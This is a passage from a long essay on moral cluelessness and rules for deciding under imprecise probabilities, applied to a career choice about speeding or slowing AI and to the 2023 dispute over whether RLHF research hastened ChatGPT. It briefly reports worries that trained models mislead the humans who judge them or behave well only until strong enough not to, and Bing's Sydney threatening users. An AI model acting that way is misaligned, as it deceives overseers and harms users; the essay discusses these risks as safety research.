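If the engineer takes the Speed job, she will catch a different train, hold up different drivers and introduce different friends to each other. Different children will be born as a result, and one of them may start a war in 2150. Staying at the railway would have the same kinds of effects, through different people. She has no reason to think either job is more likely to produce the person who starts the war, so she is simply clueless about these effects and can leave them out of her decision.

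She can't do the same with the time people have to prepare for advanced AI. Speed would tend to shorten it, and it is not equally plausible that timetabling software would shorten it by as much. Her choice between Speed and Neutral appears to meet all three of Greaves's conditions.

For the first condition, she can point to a careful company's lead, the smaller steps in capability, and what she would learn for safety research. For the second, she can point to lost preparation time and rivals who might hurry to catch up.

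The third condition is about weighing these reasons. She would need to know, for example, how many months of extra lead for a careful company make up for one month less of preparation. There are no records of other civilisations developing advanced AI from which she could estimate this. Even a single effect can be hard to judge. A change in which company leads could make the new leader more cautious, but it could also make the companies behind it take less care over safety.

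Her choice between Speed and Slow meets the conditions for much the same reasons. Choosing between two identical desks on the same team would also change who is born, but it would not meet the conditions.

Shiller doubts that even the simple effects are as large as Lenman thought. If some natural events are truly random, any act leaves open an enormous number of possible futures, and their range may be much the same whatever we do. He compares this to putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle, which doesn't change the odds of drawing any particular card. Killing Angie would have prevented Hitler's birth, but it might not have made someone like Hitler much less likely. Even if Shiller is right, the engineer still has to worry about how much time people have to prepare, because shortening it may rule out some futures.

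### Making a best estimate

Greaves considers a sceptic who thinks there is nothing special about complex cluelessness. On the standard Bayesian view, in which rational people have a precise credence in every claim, the engineer should think about the arguments, settle on her probabilities and choose the job with the highest expected value. A colleague with the same evidence might settle on slightly different probabilities and choose another job. According to the sceptic, both would act rationally, and neither would have reason to feel uneasy.

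Greaves says this may be the correct answer, but she doesn't accept it yet because it seems to leave something out. Many people attracted to effective altruism give little or nothing because they aren't confident that their money does good. Others give less than they otherwise would to hedge their bets. She thinks even committed donors feel some of this discomfort.

Having to choose arbitrarily doesn't explain the engineer's unease. In an old story, Buridan's ass starves between two equally good piles of hay because it can't decide which to eat. Most people in its place would pick a pile and feel fine because they would know the piles were equal, but the engineer doesn't know that about her jobs. Similarly, Cowen points out that someone who thinks Beethoven and Mozart are roughly equal doesn't have to declare Beethoven the better composer after the discovery of one more of his two-minute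 piano pieces. If they had judged the two exactly equal, the extra piece should have settled it. A slightly nicer office would be reason enough to choose between two jobs the engineer knew to be equally good, but it would hardly settle whether Speed is good for humanity.

Greaves explores whether people in this position should have imprecise credences, represented by a set of probability functions instead of just one. She finds one version of this idea promising but reaches no firm conclusion. In *Simplifying Cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) tries to show that cluelessness is a real and important problem without relying on imprecise credences.

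In a forum post that shares its title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, with Lenman's paper, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggests a way to accept the discomfort and still go by expected value. He imagines a box from the gods that will either cause or prevent a future holocaust if opened, and its owner has no clue which. She should care enormously and badly want more information, but her ignorance gives her no reason to open the box or to leave it shut. Chappell concludes that deep uncertainty can make it right to feel anguish without changing what we should do.

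A commenter on the post noticed that the box is a case of simple cluelessness. The commenter asked how anyone could weigh the effects of saving a child on farm animals, wild animals, economic growth and the climate without being arbitrary. Chappell tentatively suggested treating the uncertainty about probabilities as one more kind of uncertainty and averaging over it. The commenter replied that there may be no uniquely justified way to take the average, and the exchange ended there. For the engineer, this is the main point in dispute. If she may choose her weights by judgment, she can calculate an answer and take a job, but if the weights need a better justification than that, the answer only reflects the weights she happened to choose.

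Greaves has a reason to take the sceptic seriously, because her three conditions also fit everyday decisions, such as whether to have children, whether to give up caffeine and which job to accept. Most people make these decisions partly by arbitrary judgment and without much worry. Greaves thinks that someone who was paralysed whenever the arguments were inconclusive would have something close to a mental illness. She suggests that either donors are also wrong to be so troubled, or her conditions don't explain what troubles them.

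People choosing a job for themselves soon find out whether they like it, and can leave, but the engineer will probably never find out whether she made humanity's survival more or less likely. This may explain why she feels worse than someone choosing a job for the salary, but it doesn't prove that she needs a different rule for choosing.

### Yim's objection

In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), Elaine Lok-Lam Yim argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. She returns to the example of helping an old lady across the road. Future research might show that old ladies often tell their grandchildren about kind things people have done. If so, helping one could systematically affect how the next generation behaves, and the case would no longer be simple.

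Greaves could reply that her conditions are about the reasons a person has now. Future research might find that such stories make children kinder, or that they bore children and put them off kindness. Until somebody has evidence either way, these possible findings may be as balanced as the stories about dictators.

This reply works only for people who haven't thought much about the case. Someone who knows a little about grandmothers already has some reason to expect the stories to do good, and with more thought she could find a reason to expect harm, but the two reasons wouldn't be symmetrical. When the stakes are enormous, the chances have to match so exactly that even a weak reason could matter more than getting the old lady safely across the road. Yim is therefore right that few acts are simple from beginning to end. Thinking harder about a simple case could even make it complex.

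Greaves's distinction is more useful when applied to the separate effects of an act than to the act as a whole. Helping the old lady has some effects with exact counterparts, such as which strangers meet, and perhaps a few without them, such as what her grandchildren hear. Faster AI progress also has both kinds of effect, but the main reasons people have given for or against taking the job are effects without counterparts.

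Yim's objection therefore implies that more choices are complex, and the engineer's choice is no simpler as a result. The objection also applies to the railway job, because better timetables affect where people live.

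## 2019 to 2022: rules for choosing without a single probability

The engineer has reasons for and against Speed but no justified way to weigh them. Greaves had considered whether someone in this position should stop trying to assign one exact probability to everything. The idea goes back at least to the 1970s, and philosophers had already worked out several rules for choosing without exact probabilities. From 2019, they asked what those rules imply for people who want to improve the long-run future.

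A probability function assigns a number to every claim a person might consider. On the standard Bayesian view, one such function describes a rational person's beliefs. On the rival view, her beliefs may be too indefinite for that, and a set of functions, called her representor, describes them better. If the functions in the set give rain probabilities from 0.2 to 0.7, her credence in rain is that entire range. Philosophers sometimes picture the representor as a committee whose members each have exact opinions and disagree with one another.

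Suppose the engineer's representor contains two functions, A and B. Under A, having a careful company in the lead matters a great deal, and losing a little preparation time does not matter much. Under B, preparation time matters most, and rivals quickly copy whatever her team achieves. She works out the expected value of each job under each function, counting Neutral as zero. The numbers are invented and the units arbitrary.

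| | Speed | Neutral | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function A | +4 | 0 | −3 |
| Function B | −6 | 0 | +5 |

A Bayesian would tell her to decide how much weight A and B deserve and take the average. If she gives A 60 percent, Speed is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0 and Slow is worth 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × 5 = 0.2, so she should campaign for a pause. If she gives A 62 percent, Speed is worth 0.2 and Slow only 0.04, so she should build frontier models. But nothing she knows supports 62 over 60. Many philosophers prefer representors for this reason. James Joyce, one of the main defenders of representors, thinks that even an ideally rational person would have indefinite opinions if her evidence were incomplete or pointed both ways.

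People also seem to treat unknown chances differently from known ones. In a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Offered $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from the urn, many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but they also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. Bayesians can reply that people are making a mistake.

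Someone who has a representor can no longer maximise expected value, because each option has several expected values. She needs another rule.

### Bednets and wishes

In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen tested one such rule on a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children, for about $7,500 each on average. In 2013 it let Miles Scott, a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia, spend a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. The Against Malaria Foundation, which Greaves had also used as her example, could save a young child's life for a little under $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks the choice is easy, since saving a life is better than granting a wish.

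Mogensen argues that it isn't easy for someone who cares only about doing the most good.

1. Under any reasonable probability function, nearly all the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their effects on the long run. By one of Bostrom's estimates, reducing extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth vastly more than every life a donor could save directly.
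2. The evidence about these effects is poor. Some studies find that parents have fewer children when child mortality falls, enough to offset the lives saved, while others find that the offset is only partial. As Greaves had noted, it is also unclear whether a larger population is good or bad.
3. A reasonable person's representor should therefore contain at least one function under which the money does more good at Make-A-Wish.
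4. Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some other option has higher expected value under every function in the representor.

It follows that the donor doesn't have to choose the bednets, and she doesn't have to choose the wishes either.

The third step is the weakest, as Mogensen admits. There is no accepted theory of how wide a representor should be. One proposal is that it should cover every chance the evidence leaves open, but Joyce has a counterexample. You draw a coin at random from an urn. Each coin has a black side and a grey side, and for every coin that favours black, another favours grey by the same amount. Your coin could have any bias, yet your credence in black should plainly be one half. Mogensen relies on intuition instead, and thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who believes the evidence about bednets is good enough.

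He is inclined to believe that the bednets are better, but he lacks a decision theory that supports this conclusion, takes the long run seriously and doesn't play down how little we know. He expects the same problem with projects aimed directly at the long run, such as warning people about the dangers of AI, because there is no good evidence that they achieve their aims.

### Five rules and three jobs

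Maximality is one of several rules for people with representors. They give the engineer different answers.

- **Maximality.** Speed is better than Neutral under A and worse under B. The same kind of disagreement arises between Slow and Neutral, and between Speed and Slow. No job beats another under both functions, so she may take any of the three.
- **E-admissibility**, which Mogensen calls the liberal rule. An option is permissible only if it is best under at least one function in the representor. The set is usually convex, meaning that it also contains every weighted average of its members. Speed is best under A and Slow under B. If an average gives A a share p of the weight, Speed is worth 10p − 6 and Slow is worth 5 − 8p. Speed is above zero whenever p is more than 0.6, and Slow whenever p is less than 0.625, so at least one of them always beats Neutral. The rule excludes Neutral.
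- **Maximin expected value.** Judge each option by its lowest expected value and choose the option whose lowest is highest. The lowest values are −6 for Speed, −3 for Slow and 0 for Neutral, so she should stay at the railway.
- **Minimax regret.** The regret of an option under a function is how far it falls short of the best option under that function. Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Speed's largest regret is 11 (under B, where Slow would have been worth 5), Slow's is 7 and Neutral's is 5. She should again stay at the railway.
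- **Robust satisficing.** Decide what counts as good enough, then choose an option that is good enough under as much of the representor as possible. If the engineer will accept anything down to −4, Slow and Neutral pass under both functions and Speed fails under B. The rule excludes only Speed.

Mogensen claims only that nobody can rule out maximality, not that it is correct. Its attraction is that it doesn't impose a preference where the functions disagree. Its most obvious fault is that it can permit an option that is not best under any function. For example, it permits the engineer to stay at the railway, although that job is not best under any weighting of A and B.

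E-admissibility avoids this fault, but whether it permits an option can depend oddly on what else is available. Suppose the campaign withdraws its offer, leaving her only Speed and Neutral. Neutral is now the better option under B, so the rule permits it. When the campaign renews its offer, the rule forbids Neutral again, even though Slow isn't clearly better than Neutral.

This makes some sense, though. If faster AI is bad for the world, working to slow it down ought to do more good than writing timetables. Similarly, someone who fears that bednets harm the world through population growth should presumably fund family planning before Make-A-Wish. But Mogensen doubts that donors can count on finding a charity that reliably fixes whatever problem they fear. The engineer has the same reason for doubt. If a pause campaign is worth +4 under B instead of +5, Neutral becomes the best job for any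 weighting that gives A between about 57 and 60 percent, so the rule permits all three jobs again.

The choice that minimax regret recommends can change when someone adds an option nobody would pick. Suppose the engineer gets a fourth offer, to campaign for a permanent worldwide ban on AI research, worth −20 under A and +12 under B. The ban's largest regret is 24, so by this rule she should reject it. But under B, Neutral now falls short of the best option by 12, while Slow's largest regret is still 7. She should therefore leave the railway for the pause campaign because of an offer she has turned down.

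Climate researchers use the rule anyway. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to rival models of the climate and the economy. The method averages over uncertain numbers within each model but assigns no probabilities to the models themselves. As the title indicates, it favours faster cuts in emissions.

### Where zero is

Maximin selects the railway only because the engineer measured everything from the railway. Suppose she had started with an offer from the AI company and counted Speed as zero. Neutral would then be worth −4 under A and +6 under B, and Slow would be worth −7 and +11. Speed would have the highest minimum, 0, so maximin would select it. If she counted Slow as zero, maximin would select Slow. No job is better than another under both functions, so whichever she counts as zero, the other two will each have a negative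 value under A or B.

The usual version of the rule avoids this by using the total value of the future instead of differences from a baseline, but then the answer depends on facts that have nothing to do with her choice. Suppose that if she stays at the railway, the future is worth 50 under A and 60 under B. Speed is then worth 54 under both, while Slow is worth 47 and 65, so maximin selects Speed. If staying is worth 60 under A and 50 under B, Speed is worth 64 and 44, Slow is worth 57 and 55, and maximin selects Slow. The differences between the jobs are the same in both cases. The engineer prepares for whichever function gives humanity's future the lower value overall, and Mogensen doubts that rationality can require so much pessimism.

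The choice of baseline does not affect maximality, E-admissibility or minimax regret, because these rules compare the options under one function at a time. It does affect satisficing if the floor is set at a fixed distance from the baseline. For example, a floor four units below the baseline excludes only Speed when the baseline is Neutral, and only Slow when the baseline is Speed.

### Robust decision making

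Planners of dams, power grids and climate policy have a similar problem, though on a shorter timescale. They can often list what might happen but not agree on how likely any of it is, which they call deep uncertainty. Around 2000, Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for such cases called robust decision making. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), Lempert writes that the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions.

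The Oxford philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) explain the method in *Tough enough?* through an early study by Lempert and David Robalino, who wanted to know whether governments should subsidise energy-saving technology as well as tax carbon.

1. They built a computer model in which many simulated energy users, with different preferences, decide what to use.
2. They chose three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
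3. They gave each uncertain number in the model a plausible range. Because the possible combinations were far too many to run, a search program picked out 1,611 to stand for the rest.
4. They found the five numbers that mattered most, varied them, and calculated each policy's regret in every resulting scenario.
5. They looked for the conditions under which each policy did well or badly. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if users differed in their preferences and the new technology either became cheaper with scale or was something people learned about by adopting it.
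6. They searched the full range of combinations for counterexamples, which could lead to better policies and another round of analysis.

Robalino and Lempert brought in probabilities only near the end, to see how likely severe climate damage would have to be before the best policy changed. The engineer could do the same by asking whether A deserves more than about 61 percent of the weight, the point at which Speed and Slow are equally good. That may be easier than finding an exact figure, but it wouldn't help much if she could only place the weight between 30 and 80 percent.

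Lempert has written that the method only reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs and does not pick the best strategy. But he and others in the field also recommend robust satisficing, which *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defines as seeking a good enough outcome under the widest set of circumstances.

### Why settle for good enough?

Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody can yet check whether robust satisficing leads to good results over centuries, so the case for it has to rest on argument. Its supporters worry that the policy that looks best under someone's best guess at the probabilities could be a disaster under others that the evidence also allows. The philosopher John Broome has given the opposite advice for climate change, which is to keep maximising expected value and do your best with the probabilities.

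Mogensen and Thorstad think the worry also counts against the other rules. Under maximality or E-admissibility, a single probability function can keep an option permissible, however badly it does under all the others. Maximin evaluates each option using only the function that gives it the lowest expected value.

They compare robust satisficing to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Suppose each voter has a single vote, and 60 percent prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy while 40 percent prefer the tax alone. If someone replaces the combined policy with two versions, one with a larger subsidy, the majority may split evenly between them, and the tax alone would win with 40 percent of the vote to 30 percent for each version. With approval voting, most of the majority would vote for both versions, and one of them would win. Planners can divide any policy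 into as many versions as they like, so a good rule's results shouldn't depend on how they divide it.

For the same reason, the two philosophers reject the field's usual habit of defining "good enough" by low regret, since regret depends on which other options are available. They prefer a fixed threshold, arguing that it would be a catastrophe if Earth became uninhabitable, even if we learned that nothing could have prevented it. The engineer's floor of −4 isn't fixed in this sense, because it is a distance from Neutral. To use a fixed threshold, she would have to ask which jobs keep humanity's prospects above some absolute level. One engineer can hardly ever make that difference, so a fixed threshold suits governments better.

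It is harder to say what it means for an option to be good enough under *more* of the representor, because comparing sizes requires a way to measure the set of functions. Suppose the engineer treats all the weighted averages of A and B evenly. Speed then meets her floor of −4 on 80 percent of them, and Slow and Neutral meet it on all of them. But if she may treat them evenly when she counts, it is unclear why she could not do the same when she averages. An even average makes Speed worth −1, Neutral 0 and Slow +1, so she should choose Slow. She would then be using a single probability function, which she had said her evidence could not support.

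Mogensen and Thorstad reply on behalf of satisficers that a measure on a set is a probability only if exactly one member of the set is the true one, and that someone like Joyce doesn't think any function in the representor is the true one. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade. The reply also fails for the most common form of robust decision making, which counts possible futures instead of probability functions, because exactly one future will happen.

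### Applications to AI policy

In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) of RAND applied robust decision making to automation. His economic model separates horizontal automation, in which machines take over tasks from people, from vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already carry out. He compared 81 packages of incentives and disincentives across thousands of scenarios, which differed in factors such as how fast automation spreads and how much it raises productivity. He scored each package by income growth, growth in inequality, regret, and how often it achieved a given goal.

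All the best packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the goal. Whether governments should also encourage horizontal automation, in which machines take over new tasks, depended mainly on how hard those tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads without help. Many packages produced moderate growth, but reaching higher targets depended more on particular technological conditions. Sytsma suggests that governments strongly encourage vertical automation and moderately restrain horizontal automation.

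This is useful advice for a finance ministry, but the outcomes he scored were income and inequality, so it can't help the engineer judge whether faster AI makes extinction more likely. He also defines robustness as the probability of reaching a goal across the scenarios, which is the kind of probability Mogensen and Thorstad suspected the method implicitly relies on. A second report, *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), estimates the cost of keeping AI as a tool and forgoing autonomous agents until 2045. Safety and other benefits outside the model would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP to offset that cost, depending on attitudes to risk. Someone who thinks agents noticeably raise the risk of extinction could decide that the safety benefits are worth that much.

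Other writers recommend the method for AI but haven't used it to compare faster and slower development. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes it because companies' own safety policies control what each company releases but adapt badly when the wider world changes. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests using it to decide which emergency capabilities a government should pay for, with the goal of finding measures that are useful in many futures or that cheaply protect against the worst ones. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course advanced AI takes. Their strategy neither tries to win the race nor restricts its pace. Measures like these may well be robust, partly because they don't address how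 fast AI should be developed.

Two economic models from 2026 deal with speed, using worst-case guarantees instead of RAND's method. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a regulator and a firm that knows more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. The regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how fast the firm may scale up its technology and revising the cap as evidence comes in. The guarantee holds whatever the firm has learned or wants. But the regulator sets the cap based on a single starting probability that the technology is good, and the engineer would need to know where that probability comes from.

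Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) comes closer to robust satisficing with fixed thresholds. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year. Both promises must hold for every level of productivity in safety research that the regulator can't rule out. In Gan's main scenario, which relies on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the expected productivity, this takes at least 17 months even if the lab uses all its computing power for safety research, and the lab has 30 months. The regulator therefore can't keep both promises if safety research is less than about 57 percent as productive as expected.

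A lab could nearly reach this limit by working only on safety at first and then developing its models at the usual pace. If safety research is as unproductive as this plan can handle, Gan puts the remaining chance of catastrophe at 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. But nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms, and a regulator who can't rule out that such research is almost useless can't make both promises.

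### Two bets on the rain

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational credences must be sharp, meaning that each is a single number. Mogensen discusses Elga's main example, which can be adapted to a forecast of rain. Someone offers you two bets, one right after the other, and you know in advance that you will be offered both. The first pays $15 if tomorrow is dry and costs you $10 if it rains. The second pays $15 if it rains and costs you $10 if it is dry. If you take both, you gain $5 whatever the weather.

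The first bet is favourable if the probability of rain is below 0.6, and the second if it is above 0.4, so anyone with a sharp credence will accept at least one. Suppose instead that your credence in rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The first bet loses money on average at the high end of that range, and the second at the low end. Maximality therefore permits you to refuse the first and then the second, even though accepting both would guarantee you $5. Elga thinks no rational person would refuse both, and that any theory permitting it is wrong.

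Defenders of representors can argue that a series of choices may be irrational even if each choice in it is rational. Refusing both bets is worth $0 and accepting both is worth $5 under every function, so maximality rules out refusing both if you apply it to whole plans. To stick to a permitted plan after refusing the first bet, you must accept the second, even though you could have refused it if it were the only bet on offer.

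Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich replied that maximin also gives the right answer to someone who thinks ahead. Once you hold the first bet, adding the second turns a possible loss into a certain gain, so you will accept it. If you refuse the first, the second is a risky bet on its own, and you will refuse it too. Knowing this, you should accept the first. The reply works for these bets, but the rule it relies on has worse problems when applied to the engineer.

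### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person making it, that leaves her worse off. Suppose the engineer accepts Speed, then leaves for the pause campaign. Maximality permits the move, since neither job is better under both functions. Later the AI company invites her back, but to a team with a weaker safety record, where her work would be worth +3 under A and −7 under B. Maximality permits this too, because +3 is better than the campaign's −3 under A. Her new job is one unit worse than her original one under both functions. A government that alternated between subsidising AI and restraining it could end up worse off in the same way.

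The rule allows her to make these moves but doesn't require her to. Someone who strictly prefers Speed to Slow, Slow to Neutral and Neutral to Speed is worse off, because she will want to make every trade and will pay a little each time. The engineer can protect herself by never taking an option that is worse, under every function, than one she has already given up.

This policy has a drawback: what she is allowed to choose depends on her history. A colleague who has the same beliefs but never held the better job is allowed to join the weaker team, but she isn't. Critics find this strange, since the two women face the same choice with the same possible results. It may seem less strange to anyone who has refused to buy a ticket because it was cheaper the day before, though that refusal could also be a mistake.

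### Do permissive rules give any guidance?

Under maximality, the engineer may take any of the jobs. Mogensen and Thorstad would blame the power that the rule gives to a single function. If her representor contained 99 functions that favoured Speed and only one that favoured Neutral, she would still be free to stay at the railway. A defender can reply that the number of functions doesn't matter, because the representor is a list of views she can't rule out, and nobody has shown that they deserve equal weight.

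Learning more may not help the engineer either. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin, so she includes every possible view about it in her representor, even those that evidence barely changes. If she tosses it a thousand times and gets 900 heads, some of those views will still imply that the next toss will almost certainly be tails. Philosophers call this belief inertia. If the engineer includes views about AI safety that are equally resistant to evidence, no amount of research will settle whether Speed is better than Neutral. She could leave out views that are unreasonably resistant, but Mogensen found no theory that specifies where to draw the line.

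People who prefer sharp credences also point to forecasters, who put single numbers on elections and wars in countries they know little about and on the whole do better than chance. This is good evidence that a rough guess can contain information even when the guesser can't justify the exact figure. But forecasters find out within months whether they were right, and can learn from base rates and from their mistakes, while nobody will ever be able to check the engineer's guess about how her career affected the next thousand years.

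Maximality still forbids her to join the weaker safety team if the company is also offering her a place on the better one, because that place is worth more under both functions. The rule can therefore guide how she does a job even when it doesn't settle which job she should take. Later writers have tried to get more guidance from representors by letting people randomise between options or by giving verdicts in degrees. In choosing between jobs, she is free to decide for reasons unrelated to the long run, such as which work she enjoys or what she has promised other people. Common sense already allows people this freedom when they choose a career or a charity, and Singer meant his argument about the bednets to reduce it.

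## 2017 to 2023: the dispute over human-feedback training and ChatGPT

The engineer's figures are invented, and nobody has real ones for a choice like hers. The closest come from a dispute in early 2023 over research that people pursued to make AI safer and that later helped make ChatGPT a success. Several participants knew the work well and put numbers on its effects.

### What the research was for

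Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to do things that people can judge more easily than they can define. A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. At that stage it can continue a passage but doesn't reliably answer a question. Developers then usually train it to imitate good answers written by people, which is called supervised fine-tuning. For RLHF, people compare or score several of the model's own answers, and a second model learns to predict their scores. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. About 98 percent of the computing power and data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, went into the first stage. The later stages mostly make it easier to use abilities the model already has.

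Christiano, who had argued with Yudkowsky about economic growth, began working on RLHF full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI, or get it to do what people intend, was to have people judge what a system does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble because people are bad at judging the consequences of complicated plans, and because a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop doing so. He wanted to work on those problems, but most researchers he spoke to took little interest in them because they thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical. He therefore set out to show that the basic version worked.

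The first project did better than Christiano expected. A 2017 trial with language models did not, and a team under Geoffrey Irving didn't finish a first version until 2019. Christiano led the team after Irving. By the time he left OpenAI at the start of 2021, some of his colleagues were putting the method into products. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman led its creation, according to the podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and they could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster.

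### Christiano's defence

In January 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thought safety researchers could hardly make progress on harder problems before they had put the basic solution into practice. Someone who warns that RLHF won't fix a speculative problem persuades few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen the problem. More ambitious proposals also use the same parts. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge and learn from the verdict.

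He thought safety researchers' work on RLHF had sped up AI only slightly, because they were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. He also thought supervised fine-tuning worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that developers had cruder tricks for fixing obvious faults. His wild guess was that he had been among the hundred people who sped up AI the most in those years, though not among the top ten, and that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, which fits his guess that he had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

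He also thought it unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters resist new ones. Such lobbying might keep taxes low, but it would be a strange way to reduce the harm they do.

Some critics also argued that RLHF may hide a model's faults, because it teaches the model to avoid what looks bad to a human judge. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF gives them realistic examples of models misleading the people who judge them, the failure they most need to study. He didn't think every improvement to RLHF was good for safety, and wanted researchers to show that each project addressed an important failure.

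He was sure that somebody else would eventually have developed RLHF if he had not. He thought companies would have adopted it at roughly the same time anyway, but developing it before it mattered commercially let safety researchers start earlier on the next problem.

### Ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, replied in the comments that he was very confused. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020 that most of the public had never used. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He guessed that this amounted to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and credited most of it to RLHF.

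Christiano gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users, made it very easy to try, and released it when people hadn't noticed how far the models had come. He thought people would have noticed anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. He also complained that if every cause of the AI boom got as much credit as Habryka gave this one, the total would far exceed the actual investment. He later took back part of this complaint, because a hundred independent causes, each raising or lowering investment by $10 billion, would typically change the total by only $100 billion, since many of them cancel.

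Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his figure of $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was happy to accept that. He estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money was aimed more directly at powerful AI than most AI investment was, and because he saw some chance that the race had made a much bigger difference.

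These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. If at least half of its effect came from RLHF, as Habryka claimed, then by his figures RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's estimate for his own part in RLHF was a few days. But agreeing on the number of weeks wouldn't have settled whether the research was good or bad. Christiano thought that waking the world up to AI a week sooner might well be a benefit, since so little work on reducing the risk was being done in any given week of 2018. Habryka worried more that Microsoft and Google had woken up, because they struck him as less careful than the labs already in the lead, and he expected regulation to be harder once both had committed to AI.

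### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano's defence relies on replaceability, the argument that an act changes little if someone else would soon have done the same. 80,000 Hours finds this a weak excuse for taking a job. The argument is more plausible for inventing a method, since only one other person has to think of the method before anyone can copy it.

In late 2022, OpenAI had two similar models that allow a rough test of RLHF's effect. It had trained one by supervised fine-tuning on the answers that people rated highest, and the other with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which RLHF made a real but modest difference. Another commenter had found the first model unimpressive in conversation, but found ChatGPT much better on the day it launched. Neither comparison reliably isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models.

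In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot called itself Sydney and was soon threatening users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took Sydney's behavior as evidence for his side, because the next best method had apparently produced something no company could sell. Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney kept repeating itself and older models trained without RLHF did not. Branwen pointed out that a method can make little difference on ordinary test questions but a large difference when thousands of people are trying to make the chatbot misbehave. I expect companies to care more about the second situation, but the whole argument depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney.

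It is also unclear who would have developed RLHF instead. Christiano named Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka didn't count Schulman as independent, because Schulman too cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI. Anthropic used RLHF early, but former OpenAI staff had founded it. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, described an RLHF chatbot called Sparrow two months before ChatGPT came out, but Irving had moved there by then. Every early example is connected to the same small group, so none shows how long the rest of the field would have taken.

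*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano from the London AI safety company Conjecture, warns against assuming that an idea obvious to you is obvious to everyone. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little market pressure, so a simple and valuable idea could go unused for years. Its best example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it spread. Once it did, labs began training models to reason this way, and the models improved significantly.

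Conjecture also argues that small gains made early have large effects later, because progress is exponential for a while. This is only partly right. Suppose capability doubles every year and someone finds a trick that raises it by 10 percent. Every later level then arrives about seven weeks early. Safety researchers never lose more than those seven weeks, even though the gap in capability keeps widening. The loss grows only if the trick also raises the rate of progress, for instance by attracting investors. If capability doubled every 11 months instead of every 12, ten doublings would take ten months less. So Habryka's claim about investment matters more than whether progress is exponential.

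Replaceability also reduces the benefits of the research. One commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner and in a different form, and that the harm still has to be weighed against the good. His answer holds if safety researchers gained more from the early start than companies did. He admitted this was doubtful. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. With hindsight, safety researchers could have let others develop RLHF and spent those years on something that worked at small scale.

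### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later, because it uses up an overhang. This argument didn't depend on what others would have done.

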